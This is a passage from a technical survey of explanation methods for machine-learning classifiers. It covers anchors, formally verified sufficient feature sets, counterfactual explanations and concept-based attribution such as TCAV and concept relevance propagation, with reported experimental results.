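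An anchor can also omit a word that the classifier depends on. Consider a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs m times, at least one copy remains after the coin tosses with probability 1 − 2^(−m), which is 0.938 for four occurrences and 0.969 for five. If the review contains "good" only once, the anchor consists of both words when "very" occurs up to four times. At five, "good" alone passes the 0.95 threshold, and the anchor no longer includes "very". Lopardo and colleagues observed the same change in the software, with some random variation. This is the same effect as in the example of the switch that was on in 96% of samples.

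For linear classifiers, they show that the anchor includes words in order of the classifier's coefficient times the rarity weight. Each occurrence of a word outside the rule is kept half the time, so fixing it raises the expected score by half of that product. The order doesn't depend on how often a word occurs, though the word's total contribution to the score does.

They conjecture that neural networks behave similarly, with the gradient in place of the coefficient. To test this, they measured the overlap between each anchor and the same number of top-ranked words, where 1 means identical sets. For a three-layer network on long IMDB film reviews, the average overlap was 0.45, rising to 0.68 for reviews that the network had classified with less than 75% confidence. When a network is very confident, many rules pass the threshold and the software picks among them almost at random, so a word's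 presence in the anchor is weak evidence that it mattered more than the words left out.

### Long rules, bins and strange images

Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary, where small changes to the input flip the prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted with a probability of only 0.57 that a man would earn more than $50,000. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, occupation and age band. It correctly shows that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to almost nobody else and does not rank the conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable in such cases.

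For numerical features, the rules also depend on how the values are divided into bins. In one anchor for the loan model, the conditions for predicting a good loan are a credit score between 649 and 699 and a loan between $5,400 and $10,000. If the model's behaviour changed at a score of 670, no condition built from these bins could capture that change, and the search would have to add other conditions to reach the precision threshold. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) objects to the common practice of reusing the same bins for every explanation, since no fixed set of bins can follow the model's boundary closely everywhere. Lopardo and colleagues mention two remedies from other researchers, learning the intervals from the data and handling continuous features without bins.

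For images, the method keeps the superpixels in the rule and fills the rest with another image. For a photograph of a beagle, this produced dogs underwater, in the sky and with human bodies, many of which the network still labelled "beagle" with over 90% confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that legs, for example, are not essential to the network's prediction. They also admit that the samples are quite unrealistic and advise against comparing explanations across images. A precision of 95% on such pictures does not imply a similar precision on photographs.

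### Checks beyond the sampled copies

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked anchors against every possible input by translating boosted trees into logical formulas and using a solver to look for exceptions. For a model that sorts animals into classes, the anchor for a pit viper was the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. On two of their five datasets, more than 99% of anchors had at least one exception, and on two others more than 80% did.

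Anchors are more reliable than these figures suggest, because this check counts a single exception as a failure, and an anchor with 95% precision has exceptions by design. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) also found that some of the inputs that had invalidated explanations could not occur in practice, according to background knowledge extracted from the data. Even with those inputs excluded, anchors and similar methods were not fully correct on most datasets.

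The results are similarly poor for neural networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) tested whether a prediction stays the same however the pixels outside the anchor vary within a set range. It did for 25% of images of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of CIFAR-10's small photographs. Other methods guarantee sufficiency, but they took minutes to hours per image, while anchors took about a second or less.

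Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They consider a user who knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, and who sees one prediction with an anchor whose precision is below 1. They prove that, for any finite random sample of other inputs, the anchor rules out no pattern of predictions that was possible before the user saw it. A deep enough tree can isolate each sampled input in its own tiny region and still reach the stated precision through its predictions elsewhere. Anchors become informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, or if the precision is exactly 1.

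This theorem concerns what a user can conclude with certainty. A precision of 95% still allows a reasonable guess about a new input, if it comes from the distribution the search used. It does not allow a firm conclusion about any particular applicant, which someone contesting a decision would need.

### Reusing rules with MAnchors

In 2018, each explanation took a few seconds to a few minutes. Larger models make the search much slower. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports an average of 513 seconds per explanation when the language model Llama 3 8B classified the sentiment of film reviews. Its method reduces this to 59 seconds, with 87% fewer samples, by reusing work from earlier explanations.

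Whenever MAnchors runs a full search, it stores the input with an intermediate rule that has reached a precision of only 0.8. This rule is short and general, so it is more likely to suit other inputs. For a new input, MAnchors finds the most similar stored input. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, a rule that relies on "best" in one sentence might become a rule about "nice" in another. The search then adds conditions until the precision reaches 0.95. If no stored input is similar enough, MAnchors runs the full search from the empty rule.

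The speedup was smaller for models that take less compute to run. The method was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast on the other models in the main experiment, which included random forests and an image network. For Llama, the average rule grew from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions and its coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, coverage on one sentiment dataset fell from 0.17 to 0.13, a drop of almost a quarter that Yu and colleagues describe as modest. Rules get longer and cover less when the stored input is not similar enough to the new one, because the stored rule brings in conditions that the new input does not need. An input's anchor can therefore depend on which inputs the system explained before it.

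The experiments also set δ to 0.6, which by the paper's definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule meets the precision threshold, compared with 95% in the 2018 paper. Yu and colleagues used the same setting for the original method, so the speed comparison is fair, but the rules have a much weaker guarantee.

### ReasonX and the inputs without a rule

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) avoids the search by reading rules off a decision tree. It trains a small tree to imitate the model, either over the whole dataset or near one input. An input follows a single path through the tree, and the conditions on that path form its rule. REASONX stores the paths as linear constraints, so users can add their own constraints and ask about partly specified inputs. In one example, a tree predicts that water is liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and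 100 degrees. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 degrees, REASONX can derive that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees for the water to be liquid.

State and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 people from the income data, using a tree that imitated the model over the whole dataset. The table gives the results for a required precision or confidence of 0.95. The depth of a tree is the largest number of conditions on any path.

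| Method | Inputs with a rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 100% | 2.66 | 0.930 | 0.174 | 0.303 |
| ReasonX, depth 3 | 70% | 2.97 | 0.979 | 0.694 | 0.009 |
| ReasonX, depth 5 | 76% | 4.00 | 0.988 | 0.602 | 0.010 |

ReasonX returned no rule for 24% to 30% of these people. This happens when the tree's prediction differs from the model's, or when the path's confidence is below the required minimum. Lowering the minimum to 0.8 reduced this share to 19% at depth 3 and 8% at depth 5.

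The averages for ReasonX leave out the inputs without a rule, which are probably the harder ones, while those for anchors include all 100 inputs. At depth 3, the average coverage of ReasonX rose from 0.607 to 0.694 as the required confidence increased, which State and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of answers. ReasonX still has higher coverage when every missing rule is counted as zero coverage, which gives an average of 0.49. Precision cannot be corrected in the same way, so the table does not show which method is more precise on the same inputs. The times also exclude initialisation.

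The wide coverage comes with less detail. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight paths, so all the people in the test share at most eight rules. The rules also describe the tree, which agreed with the model on 92% of held-out cases at depth 3, whereas anchors are tested on the model itself. ReasonX currently works only on tables. Anchors had an average measured precision of 0.930, below the required 0.95, possibly because the search guarantees precision only on the copies it generates.

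## Feature sets proved sufficient, and counterfactual changes

Anchors can have exceptions that the search never sampled. For a small enough network, a program called a verifier can rule out exceptions. Given an image classifier and a photograph, it can prove that the prediction will stay the same if certain pixels are held constant and the others vary within a stated range. Counterfactual explanations instead describe what would have to change for the prediction to change. The sets of features that guarantee a prediction can be computed from the sets that can overturn it, and vice versa.

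### Sufficient sets

Let x be the image and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. A set S of pixels is sufficient if the network predicts the same class for every image x′ with

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each pixel i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other pixel.

The whole image is always sufficient, so researchers look for smaller sets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses the term abductive explanation for a minimal sufficient set, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. A minimum set has the fewest features of any sufficient set.

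A minimal sufficient set can be larger than the smallest one, called the minimum. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use a model that answers "yes" if x3 is on, or if x1 and x2 are both on. When all three are on, {x1, x2} is minimal because neither switch guarantees the answer without the other, but the minimum is {x3}, which is sufficient by itself. In the two-switch model, {x1, x2} is the only minimal set, so it is also the minimum.

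The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen range. For handwritten digits, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets each free pixel change by up to 5% of the brightness scale, so its guarantee does not cover an image with the free background pixels painted white. A wider range strengthens the guarantee but requires more fixed pixels. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the average explanation for a digit classifier grew from 59 of the 784 pixels at ε = 0.007 to 219 at ε = 0.012.

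A sufficient set need not follow the outline of the object. For a handwritten 2, *VeriX* (Wu, 2022) produced a set that contained some background pixels as well as the digit's strokes, because changing the background might also change the prediction.

### Freeing one pixel at a time

The standard algorithm starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them in some order. At each step, it frees the next pixel along with those already left free, then runs the verifier to search for a counterexample, which is an image within the range that gets a different prediction. The algorithm fixes the pixel again if the verifier finds a counterexample and leaves it free if the verifier proves that none exists. VeriX+, the system of Wu and colleagues, also keeps a pixel fixed when the verifier cannot reach an answer, so the result is always sufficient but may not be minimal.

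In the two-switch model at (1, 1, 1), a free switch can take either value. Freeing x1 gives the counterexample (0, 1, 1), and freeing x2 gives (1, 0, 1). Freeing x3 gives no counterexample, so the three queries produce {x1, x2}.

One pass is enough to find a minimal set. Freeing more pixels only adds to the possible images, so a counterexample that prevents one pixel from being freed still exists after later pixels are freed. But the order affects which minimal set the algorithm finds. In the model with two minimal sets, trying to free x3 first leaves {x1, x2}, while trying x1 first leaves {x3}. On the digit classifier in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, starting with the pixels to which the network was least sensitive left an average of 153 pixels fixed, compared with 231 when the algorithm took the pixels in sequence. Finding a minimum set could require searching exponentially many minimal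 ones.

Each individual query is also hard to solve. Once every ReLU is fixed as either on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming can search for a counterexample quickly. However, n undecided ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that such queries are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

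The toy models show where the difficulty comes from. The two-switch model computes "and", the either-switch model computes "or", and 1 − x computes "not", so a ReLU network can encode any logical formula. Deciding whether any input turns the output on is then the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A full proof must also handle inputs between 0 and 1. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network.

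Running the queries in parallel, by testing each pixel separately and freeing all those that pass, can leave too few pixels fixed to guarantee the answer. In the either-switch model at (1, 1, 1), x1 and x2 each pass the test alone, but freeing both allows (0, 0, 1), for which the answer is "no". Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAME* that parallel tests can safely identify pixels that must stay fixed, because a pixel that produces a counterexample when it alone is free belongs to every sufficient set.

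### VeriX+ and merged neurons

VeriX+ improves the order of queries and reduces their number. For each pixel, it calculates how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel varied, and it first tries to free the pixels that could lower the score least. It then tests pixels in batches and splits a batch only if the test fails. It also checks the most likely rival classes first, since they are the most likely to provide a counterexample.

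For a small convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, these changes reduced the average explanation from 569 to 356 of the 1,024 pixels and the time from 1,898 to 251 seconds. For a similar digit network, the time fell from 439 to 42 seconds, but the explanation size barely changed. The networks were tiny, with hidden dense layers of 10 or 20 neurons.

An explanation of 356 pixels is hard for a person to use, but its size can be a sign that the prediction is wrong. On a digit network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations fixed an average of 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. Size also helped to identify images that were not digits, separating digits from traffic signs with an AUROC of 98% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect).

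*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the time per query by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that is certain to contain the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the fixed pixels are sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the method runs the original network on a counterexample from the smaller one. If the counterexample also changes the original network's prediction, the pixel being tested must stay fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

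In the paper's simplified example, fixing one of three features is sufficient to guarantee the original network's prediction. When three hidden neurons were merged into one, the predicted class's score could range from 17 to 59 and the competing class's from 4 to 28. These ranges overlap, so the test was inconclusive. When only two neurons were merged, the ranges narrowed to 37–55 and 8–22 and no longer overlapped, which proved the feature sufficient.

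The main digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, making it far larger than the networks used for VeriX+. Merging reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds. With a 100-second limit, merging left 204 pixels fixed instead of 409. On a traffic-sign network, it reduced the average time from about six and a half hours to just under three. In a separate check on traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in these explanations lay within the annotated sign, compared with 60% for anchors, although this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

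### FAME and the first ResNet

FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanations) avoids having to choose an order in advance. It calculates a bound on how much each pixel could raise each rival class relative to the predicted class. A group of pixels can safely vary together if their combined bounds stay within the predicted class's lead, which acts as a budget. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, there are two rival classes and three pixels:

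| | First rival | Second rival |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10 | 20 |
| Pixel A | 2 | 8 |
| Pixel B | 7 | 4 |
| Pixel C | 3 | 3 |

FAME finds the largest share of any single budget that each pixel would use, and starts with the pixel for which that share is smallest. The share is 30% for pixel C, 40% for A and 70% for B. Freeing C and A uses 5 units of the first budget and 11 of the second. Freeing B as well would bring the first total to 12, which exceeds that budget, so B stays fixed.

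The bounds are sound, so FAME never frees a pixel that could change the prediction. But they can overstate a pixel's effect, so FAME may keep pixels that an exact verifier would free. To tighten the bounds, FAME limits how many further pixels may vary at once, frees a batch, and recalculates them. An exact verifier can then test the remaining pixels if the network is small enough.

The next table compares FAME with VeriX+ on the small networks from the VeriX+ experiments. Each cell gives the average explanation size and the time in seconds. The first column of results comes from Wu and colleagues, and the others come from Boumazouza and colleagues, who used a different computer.

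| Network | VeriX+, 2024 | VeriX+, rerun | FAME, bounds only | FAME, exact last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dense | 180 / 28 | 280 / 14 | 225 / 9 | 224 / 14 |
| Digits, convolutional | 101 / 42 | 160 / 57 | 122 / 6 | 114 / 34 |
| Signs, dense | 334 / 150 | 313 / 56 | 333 / 5 | 333 / 9 |
| Signs, convolutional | 356 / 251 | 338 / 185 | 322 / 7 | 322 / 138 |

With the bounds alone, FAME was much faster than the rerun of VeriX+ on three of the four networks. The evidence that its explanations are smaller is weaker. They were larger than the rerun's on the dense sign network, and on both digit networks they were larger than those Wu and colleagues originally reported for VeriX+. The two papers used the same networks and values of ε, and Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain why VeriX+ did so much worse on digits in their rerun. The choice of test images or software for calculating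 bounds may have contributed.

FAME also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a network in which some connections skip layers. The model had five convolutional layers and classified small photographs from CIFAR-10. The exact VeriX+ method ran out of time or memory on it. A single round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated tightening freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU. The paper gives a lower average of 241 for the full procedure, although that procedure includes a further attempt to free pixels, and it does not resolve the discrepancy. The explanations therefore keep roughly half or three quarters of the image, depending on which average is used. Nobody knows how many of those pixels are necessary, because exact verification is infeasible. The network had also been trained to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255, the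 same range that the explanations cover, which probably made the proofs easier.

### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and did not get a loan, but would have got it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant learns of a specific change that would alter the decision, without needing to know how the model works. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a different one later.

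To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the desired output y′, and the second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, the search minimises the whole expression, increases λ, and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The suggested distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

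where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. Adding up absolute differences favours changes to a few features, which are easier to communicate. The formula needs adjusting for a yes-or-no feature with the same value in most records, since its median absolute deviation is zero.

There are usually many possible counterfactuals. Suppose that the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and 1 for the number of outstanding debts, and that either earning £15,000 more or paying off two debts would secure the loan. Dividing each change by the deviation gives distances of 1.5 and 2, so the search selects the higher income, although the applicant may find it easier to pay off the debts. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which they obtain by starting the search from different random points.

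For image classifiers, minimising a distance over pixels can produce an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. Wachter and colleagues regard adversarial examples as counterfactuals, and conclude that researchers need a better description of realistic images before they can rely on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

### Changes to the model's input and changes a person could make

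A change that flips the model's output may be impossible for a person to make. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would make a student's predicted grade equal the average. Race was coded as 0 or 1, but the search at first treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −1.

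Even with race restricted to its two codes, the search could still produce implausible suggestions. For one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, it suggested 8.4 and 20.6, because an ordinary squared distance treats a one-point change in either feature as equally large. When the distance accounted for how much each feature varies, the suggestion was 2.9 and 34.1. Both suggestions are equally faithful to the network, but only the second describes a plausible student.

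For every Black student in these examples, the restricted search changed the student's race to white. This change is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not show that the predictions were independent of race. In the two-switch model, for example, turning off x1 is a complete counterfactual, but it does not mention x2, which is equally necessary.

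Even a feature that people can change rarely changes by itself. The definition holds all other features constant, whereas someone who takes a better-paid job also changes employer and perhaps occupation. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together, but their method does not use a causal model, so the user has to know which features change together.

### How each kind of set determines the other

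A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed. It gives only the features to change, while a counterfactual also gives their new values. In the two-switch model at (1, 1, 1), {x1} and {x2} are both contrastive explanations, because turning off either switch changes the answer to "no".

In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each kind of set can be computed from the other. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. Abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa:

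| Model at (1, 1, 1) | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Two-switch | {x1, x2} | {x1}; {x2} |
| Either-switch | {x1}; {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| x3, or both x1 and x2 | {x3}; {x1, x2} | {x1, x3}; {x2, x3} |

One half of the argument is that every sufficient set must share a feature with every contrastive set. Otherwise, someone could flip the prediction by changing the features in the contrastive set while the whole sufficient set stayed fixed, which contradicts sufficiency. The last row has the same structure as an example in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021). In that example, x3 is in both contrastive sets, while x1 and x2 are in one each, so a sufficient set needs either x3 or both x1 and x2.

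The first two rows are exactly reversed, although SHAP gives both models the same scores. However, Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP scores in their experiments, so the two approaches may agree on which features matter in many practical cases.

The relationship also helps with computation, because the smallest hitting set of all the contrastive sets is a minimum sufficient set. Finding this hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that collecting contrastive examples and solving the hitting-set problem is often faster than searching for a minimum sufficient set directly. Listing every contrastive set can still be impractical for an image, because the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

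### Counterfactuals that survive other changes

An ordinary counterfactual describes a single point, so an input that differs slightly from it may still receive the original prediction. The 2026 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues addresses this by combining counterfactuals with sufficient feature sets. Their conjunctive counterfactual specifies which features to change and which must keep their current values, and guarantees a different prediction however the remaining features vary.

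In their model, x1 could stand for a steady job, x2 for savings and x3 for a guarantor. The model would then approve a loan for anyone who has a guarantor, or both a steady job and savings. An applicant at (1, 0, 0) has only the job. Finding a guarantor or building up savings would each change one feature, so the two counterfactuals are equally close. However, the guarantor secures approval whatever happens to the job and the savings, while savings help only if the applicant keeps the job.

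The method finds this condition by explaining the new prediction. At (1, 1, 0), the abductive explanation for the approval is {x1, x2}. The applicant has changed x2, so x1 must stay the same. At (1, 0, 1), the abductive explanation is {x3}, so nothing else has to stay the same.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees and ReLU networks. It generally required no more feature changes than popular methods that return a single point. It relies on exact reasoning about the model, so it has the same difficulty with large networks as abductive explanations. The guarantee also applies only to the model analysed. If the bank retrains its model before the applicant returns, it may refuse them even if they followed the advice exactly.

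## Concept-based attribution with TCAV and concept relevance propagation

A heat map can show that a classifier relied on a zebra's flank, but not whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. Concept-based methods explain predictions using properties a person can name, such as "striped". They identify these properties from the network's activations, the numbers its units output, so they are not model-agnostic. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how the output responds to a concept the user has chosen. Concept relevance propagation instead starts with the units that mattered for one prediction, which the user then has to name.

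### From example pictures to a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV with the question of whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, which need not come from the training data, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one chosen layer. These activations place each picture at a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary between the striped and random pictures in this space. The concept activation vector, or concept direction, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

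The next step measures how the zebra score changes when the activations move a little way in that direction. Let a be the activations for picture x, h the part of the network that turns them into the zebra score, and v the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.

Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), and the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step in that direction raises the zebra score by 0.4 times the length of the step.

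A picture's sensitivity to a concept is a local explanation, because it applies only to that picture. The TCAV score describes a whole class. It is the fraction of the class's pictures with positive sensitivity, so it ignores how large each sensitivity is. If five zebra pictures have sensitivities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −2, the TCAV score is 0.8, even though the average sensitivity is −0.2.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, gives a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore train the direction many times, typically 500, each against a different batch of random pictures. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random directions. In one layer of the image network GoogleNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras,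 but the test rejected it. Among the concepts that passed, "striped" always ranked as the most important texture for zebras.

Every run uses the same example pictures, so the test will not detect a problem with them. For example, if all the striped pictures show fabric, all 500 directions may partly represent fabric.

### Captions, heat maps and eye scans

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written across each picture. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, then tested them on pictures without captions. A network that had learned to rely on the captions should do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, the networks differed in how much they relied on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely followed these differences.

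Kim and colleagues then used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to make heat maps for two of the networks, and showed them to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

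This is good evidence against the heat maps but weaker evidence that TCAV helps people, because the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the known answer themselves and did not ask participants to interpret them.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also applies TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4. For grade 4, concepts that doctors use to diagnose it had high scores, and an irrelevant concept had a low one. For grade 1, the network also responded to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of grade 2. This fits the network's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. A doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight for grade 1. Nobody tested whether that would correct the grades, so the network's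 response to the aneurysms is a plausible but unproven cause of the errors.

### When a direction does not match its name

The user names a direction after the example pictures, but the direction may represent something else that those pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, apparently because the direction had captured what chief executives wear.

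Nicolson and colleagues call such concepts entangled. Suppose the zebra score depends on the two-unit layer only through the second unit, which responds to red, so the gradient is (0, 1). If many of the striped examples are also red, the direction for "striped" might still be (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity to "striped" is then 0.8, although stripes have no effect on the output. When Nicolson and colleagues applied TCAV to a melanoma classifier, entanglement made the results uninterpretable. They also found that changing the contrasting pictures, not just the positive examples, could substantially change what a direction meant.

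A direction can also depend on the concept's position. If every example has its stripes on the left, the direction may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues build separate directions for different positions, which can be used to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different collections of labelled pictures led to very different explanations of the same model. They also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. If a concept is harder to recognise than a zebra, it is doubtful that the network uses that concept to identify zebras.

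TCAV results can also depend on the choice of layer. Nicolson and colleagues define two directions in different layers as consistent if adding either one to its own layer has the same effect on the rest of the network for every input. Directions usually fail this test because of nonlinearities such as ReLU. Adding 1 to a ReLU unit's input of 3 raises its output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing, so no fixed addition after the ReLU has the same effect for every input. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and visualising any dependence on position.

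### Noisy signs, and sensitivity without use

Using more random examples makes the concept direction more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that its variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the trained classifier with a faster calculation and obtains similar TCAV explanations.

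A TCAV score can be unstable even when the concept direction is stable. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that this happens because the score counts signs. If a concept has no real influence, its estimated sensitivity falls slightly above or below zero, and more examples bring it closer to zero without making its sign consistent. TCAV uses one estimated direction for the whole class, so the signs for many zebras can flip together.

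Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and α controls how steeply the function rises. With α = 1, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.504 and 0.496, instead of 1 and 0. They also argue against the common practice of splitting the examples among several directions and averaging the scores. Training one direction on all of them makes better use of the same examples.

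In TCAV, the accuracy of the linear classifier measures whether a layer encodes a concept, and the sensitivity is taken to measure whether the network uses it. But the sensitivity describes how adding stripes would change the zebra score, not how the stripes already in the picture affected it. For example, if the score is 2a1 − a2, where a1 and a2 are the layer's activations, the gradient is (2, −1) for every picture, so the sensitivity to "striped" is 0.4 even for a picture with no stripes.

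Because TCAV relies on the plain gradient, saturation causes the opposite error. We can treat the three switches of the either-switch model as units in a layer, with "x1 is on" as the concept. At (1, 1, 1) the output has levelled off, so the gradient and the sensitivity are both zero, even though turning on x1 alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, extend layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) so that it can explain one concept at a time. An ordinary LRP map adds up the relevance from every unit. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) lets relevance pass only through the units that the user selects:

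Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) mⱼRⱼ.

The mask mⱼ is 1 for a selected unit and 0 for any other unit in the same layer. The rest of the formula is the basic LRP rule.

In the small network used earlier to explain LRP, x1 had a relevance of −1, which combined a contribution of 2 through the hidden neuron h1 and one of −3 through h2. If h1 detected fur and h2 detected eyes, CRP would produce a separate heat map for each concept. The map totals, 6 for "fur" and −1 for "eyes", would show how much each concept contributed.

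In a convolutional network, the selected unit is usually a whole filter. Researchers usually identify what a filter detects by collecting the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the images in which it receives the most relevance, because a filter can respond strongly to an image without affecting the prediction.

One filter in the image network VGG-16 shows how activation and relevance can differ. The pictures that activated it most showed brightly coloured cars, and it also responded strongly to bananas and artichokes. The classes for which it was most relevant were alligators, limousines and crocodiles. For the most relevant alligator picture, the filter ranked second in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. For the ambulance picture that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. Naming the filter after the ambulance would describe what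 activates it, even though it contributes little to the network's prediction for that picture.

### A watermark on a safe

In one of the paper's examples, a version of VGG-16 classified a photograph of a safe. The ordinary heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues looked for the filters with the most relevance inside that band. One of these was filter 361. The pictures that activated it most included spider webs and whiskers, which suggests that it detects thin white lines. But the pictures in which it was most relevant mostly contained written characters.

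The researchers then set the 20 most relevant filters in the band to zero, one after another. The changes in the network's confidence showed that these filters helped it recognise the safe but were not decisive, so it must also have used other features. A heat map cannot provide this evidence, but the test covered only one photograph.

They also started from filter 361 and searched for other classes in which it was relevant, including whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Many of the pictures carried similar watermarks that were hard to see. The network had learned to use watermarks as a shortcut for several classes, much as an older classifier had used a copyright tag to detect horses. But the filter also had legitimate uses, such as recognising a puma's whiskers, so deleting it could make the network worse at other classes.

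People still name the concepts. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker (a woodpecker), Achtibat and colleagues identified filters they labeled "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and found that the dotted texture contributed most. They acknowledge that these labels reflect their subjective reading of the example pictures.

A filter also does not necessarily correspond to one concept. The filter for cars and alligators responds to at least two. In another network, four filters all responded to buttons, but those for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while one for keyboard layouts did the opposite. Merging all four into one "button" concept would have hidden how the network tells the two classes apart.

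### Can people use the maps?

Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a black border around the picture. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations of the classifiers' predictions and decided whether the border had influenced those predictions. Each group of 25 people saw only one kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
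|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

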